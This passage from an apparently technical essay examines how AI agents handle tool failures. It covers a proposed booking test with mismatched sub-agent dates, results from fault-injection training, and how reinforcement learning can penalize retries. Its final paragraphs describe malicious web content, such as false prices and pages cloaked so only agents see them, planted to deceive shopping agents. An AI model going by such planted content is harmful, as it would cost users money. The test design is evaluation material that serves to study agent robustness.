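| Hotel wrong | June 10–12 | June 3–5 |
| Flights wrong | June 3–5 | June 10–12 |
| Both wrong | June 10–12 | June 10–12 |

A run passes if the simulated booking records show a hotel and flights for June 3 to 5. When the sub-agents received different dates, a run also passes if the agent books nothing and tells the user about the conflict. The agent passes the test if at least eight of ten runs pass in each of the first three versions.

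Including both mismatched versions prevents an agent from passing by always trusting the same sub-agent. An agent that picks a date by coin flip would pass at least eight of ten runs in one mismatched version about 5.5% of the time (56/1,024), and in both about 0.3% of the time. The tester should report the "both wrong" version separately, because the sub-agents agree in that version, so only an agent that routinely checks a second source can pass.

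Comparing the booking records with the logged truth is safer than asking a language model whether the agent behaved well. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), two model judges agreed only moderately when sorting agents' behavior into types (kappa 0.58), but much more when comparing answers with the known truth (0.91).

The log must also contain a call from each sub-agent, because a harness that reuses one stored reply would make the failure consistent. The test is a proposal, and its thresholds are judgment calls that a tester could tighten with more runs.

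### Training agents on injected faults

In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four open-weight models on about 50,000 example runs. Some 80% of the runs contained a tool failure followed by a recovery written by GPT-5, and the rest had no failures. When a fine-tuned agent encounters an error, it also looks up the most similar of more than 55 stored failures and applies the recovery recorded for it.

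The share of injected failures from which each model recovered was:

| Model | Original model | After training | After training, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

Training alone added 27 to 38 percentage points, and the lookup added another 15 to 31. This is good evidence that models can learn to recover from failures like the ones in their training data, but weaker evidence about real tools, because GPT-5 also simulated the tools and graded the results. The paper reports a separate test on errors the models hadn't seen, but the recovery rates it gives match the main test's to the first decimal, so it is hard to tell how well the skill generalizes.

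Most of the training failures seem to be signaled. Of the eleven examples in the printed catalog, nine are network errors or HTTP error codes, and two are replies that the receiving software rejects as unreadable or the wrong type. But the full list is longer, and some of the injected failures were partial results. Vuddanti and colleagues also excluded episodes with non-reproducible outputs from their benchmark, which would tend to remove inconsistent failures.

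An agent trained this way may get better at responding to error messages without getting better at noticing wrong values. That is an inference, since the team didn't report results separately for unsignaled failures. A developer could test it by training one model on signaled errors only and another on a mix that includes plausible wrong values, then comparing them on wrong values and also on clean runs, because the second model might learn to distrust every result.

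Faults can also enter training by accident. Shao and colleagues ran out of search credits while training DR Tulu by reinforcement learning, which favors behavior that scores well. The search failures were probably signaled, and probably consistent until someone bought more credits, so retrying couldn't have worked. Shao and colleagues saw retries rise and reward fall in the training curves, but they didn't test whether the episodes left the model with worse habits.

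*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how training could give agents bad habits. Training often compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the worse ones less likely. If an attempt ends in a wrong answer while others succeed, the penalty covers every tool call in it, including retries that worked. The paper also found that incorrect attempts contained more retries than correct ones.

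An inconsistent fault should make this worse. If a search outage affects only some attempts, those attempts score lower for a reason unrelated to the model's choices, and training penalizes whatever the model did in them. If the outage affects all attempts equally, their scores drop together and the comparison between them changes little. This follows from how training compares attempts, but none of these studies has measured it.

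Developers can remove the difference by reusing replies. The system in *ModalSearcher* (2026) stores each search result and returns it whenever the same query comes up again within a group of attempts. This saves money and makes training more stable. But a model trained this way never gets two different answers to the same query, so it may learn that repeating a search is pointless. With a live search API, an agent sometimes finds out that something is wrong by repeating a search.

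Failed attempts also need careful scoring. *ModalSearcher* ends an attempt after three consecutive rounds of errors and gives a reward of 0.1 if the agent caused them, for example with a malformed call, but 0 if the tool was unstable. An agent with a broken tool therefore scores slightly lower than one that wrote bad calls. Developers could instead use the injector's log to identify attempts with broken tools and leave them out of the training update. If the agent is meant to learn to handle the fault, they should keep the attempt and reward a sensible response, such as reporting that the tool is down.

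### Where the axes fit badly

The three axes are independent by definition, but some combinations are much more common in practice. Explicit errors dominate the fault profile that Iannillo and colleagues built from bug reports, and tools rarely warn that they will be late. A test suite with equal numbers of all eight combinations would overstate the rare ones. It seems better to report a score for each combination and weight the scores by how often those failures occur in the tools an agent uses.

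The axes also leave out persistence, which often determines whether a retry helps. The 2004 paper treats persistence as a property of faults, the causes of failures, so two failures in the same combination can need opposite responses. For example, the *PALADIN* catalog recommends waiting and retrying after a 503 error, which means that a service is temporarily unavailable, but stopping after a 403 error, which means that the user lacks permission. Both are signaled content failures at the agent's interface, and both may be consistent.

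Iannillo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of persistence. Permanent failures recur on every call until someone fixes the cause, transient ones disappear without intervention, and intermittent ones come and go in bursts. Combining these with the eight combinations of the three axes gives 24 cases. That is a lot to test, but some distinction of this kind is hard to avoid, because agents in the ToolMaze benchmark recovered from explicit errors less than half as often when the errors persisted.

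An agent usually can't tell from the first failure how long the problem will last, because a "service unavailable" message looks the same whether the outage lasts a minute or a month. It can only retry a few times and then stop. Persistence is also easy to confuse with inconsistency. If one of three copies of a tool is broken and each call goes to a random copy, the agent sees a failure that comes and goes, while the operator sees one copy that always fails. The agent's best response is the same in either case, but the operator's repair is different.

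The three axes also fit malicious outputs poorly. Suppose one shop's web page lists a lamp at $15 because of a typing mistake, and another shop lists it at $15 to lure an agent into an order that will cost $50 at checkout. The three axes put both in the same place, as unsignaled content failures, while the 2004 scheme separates them by cause because only one is malicious.

Checking a second source usually exposes a typing mistake, but an attacker may have planted the same false price on several sites. An attacker can also show the false page only to agents, so that a person who opens it in a browser finds nothing wrong. Iannillo and colleagues exclude attackers from their fault model, and Sigdel and Baral assume that the tools themselves aren't malicious, so an agent that passes tests like theirs may still be easy for an attacker to deceive.
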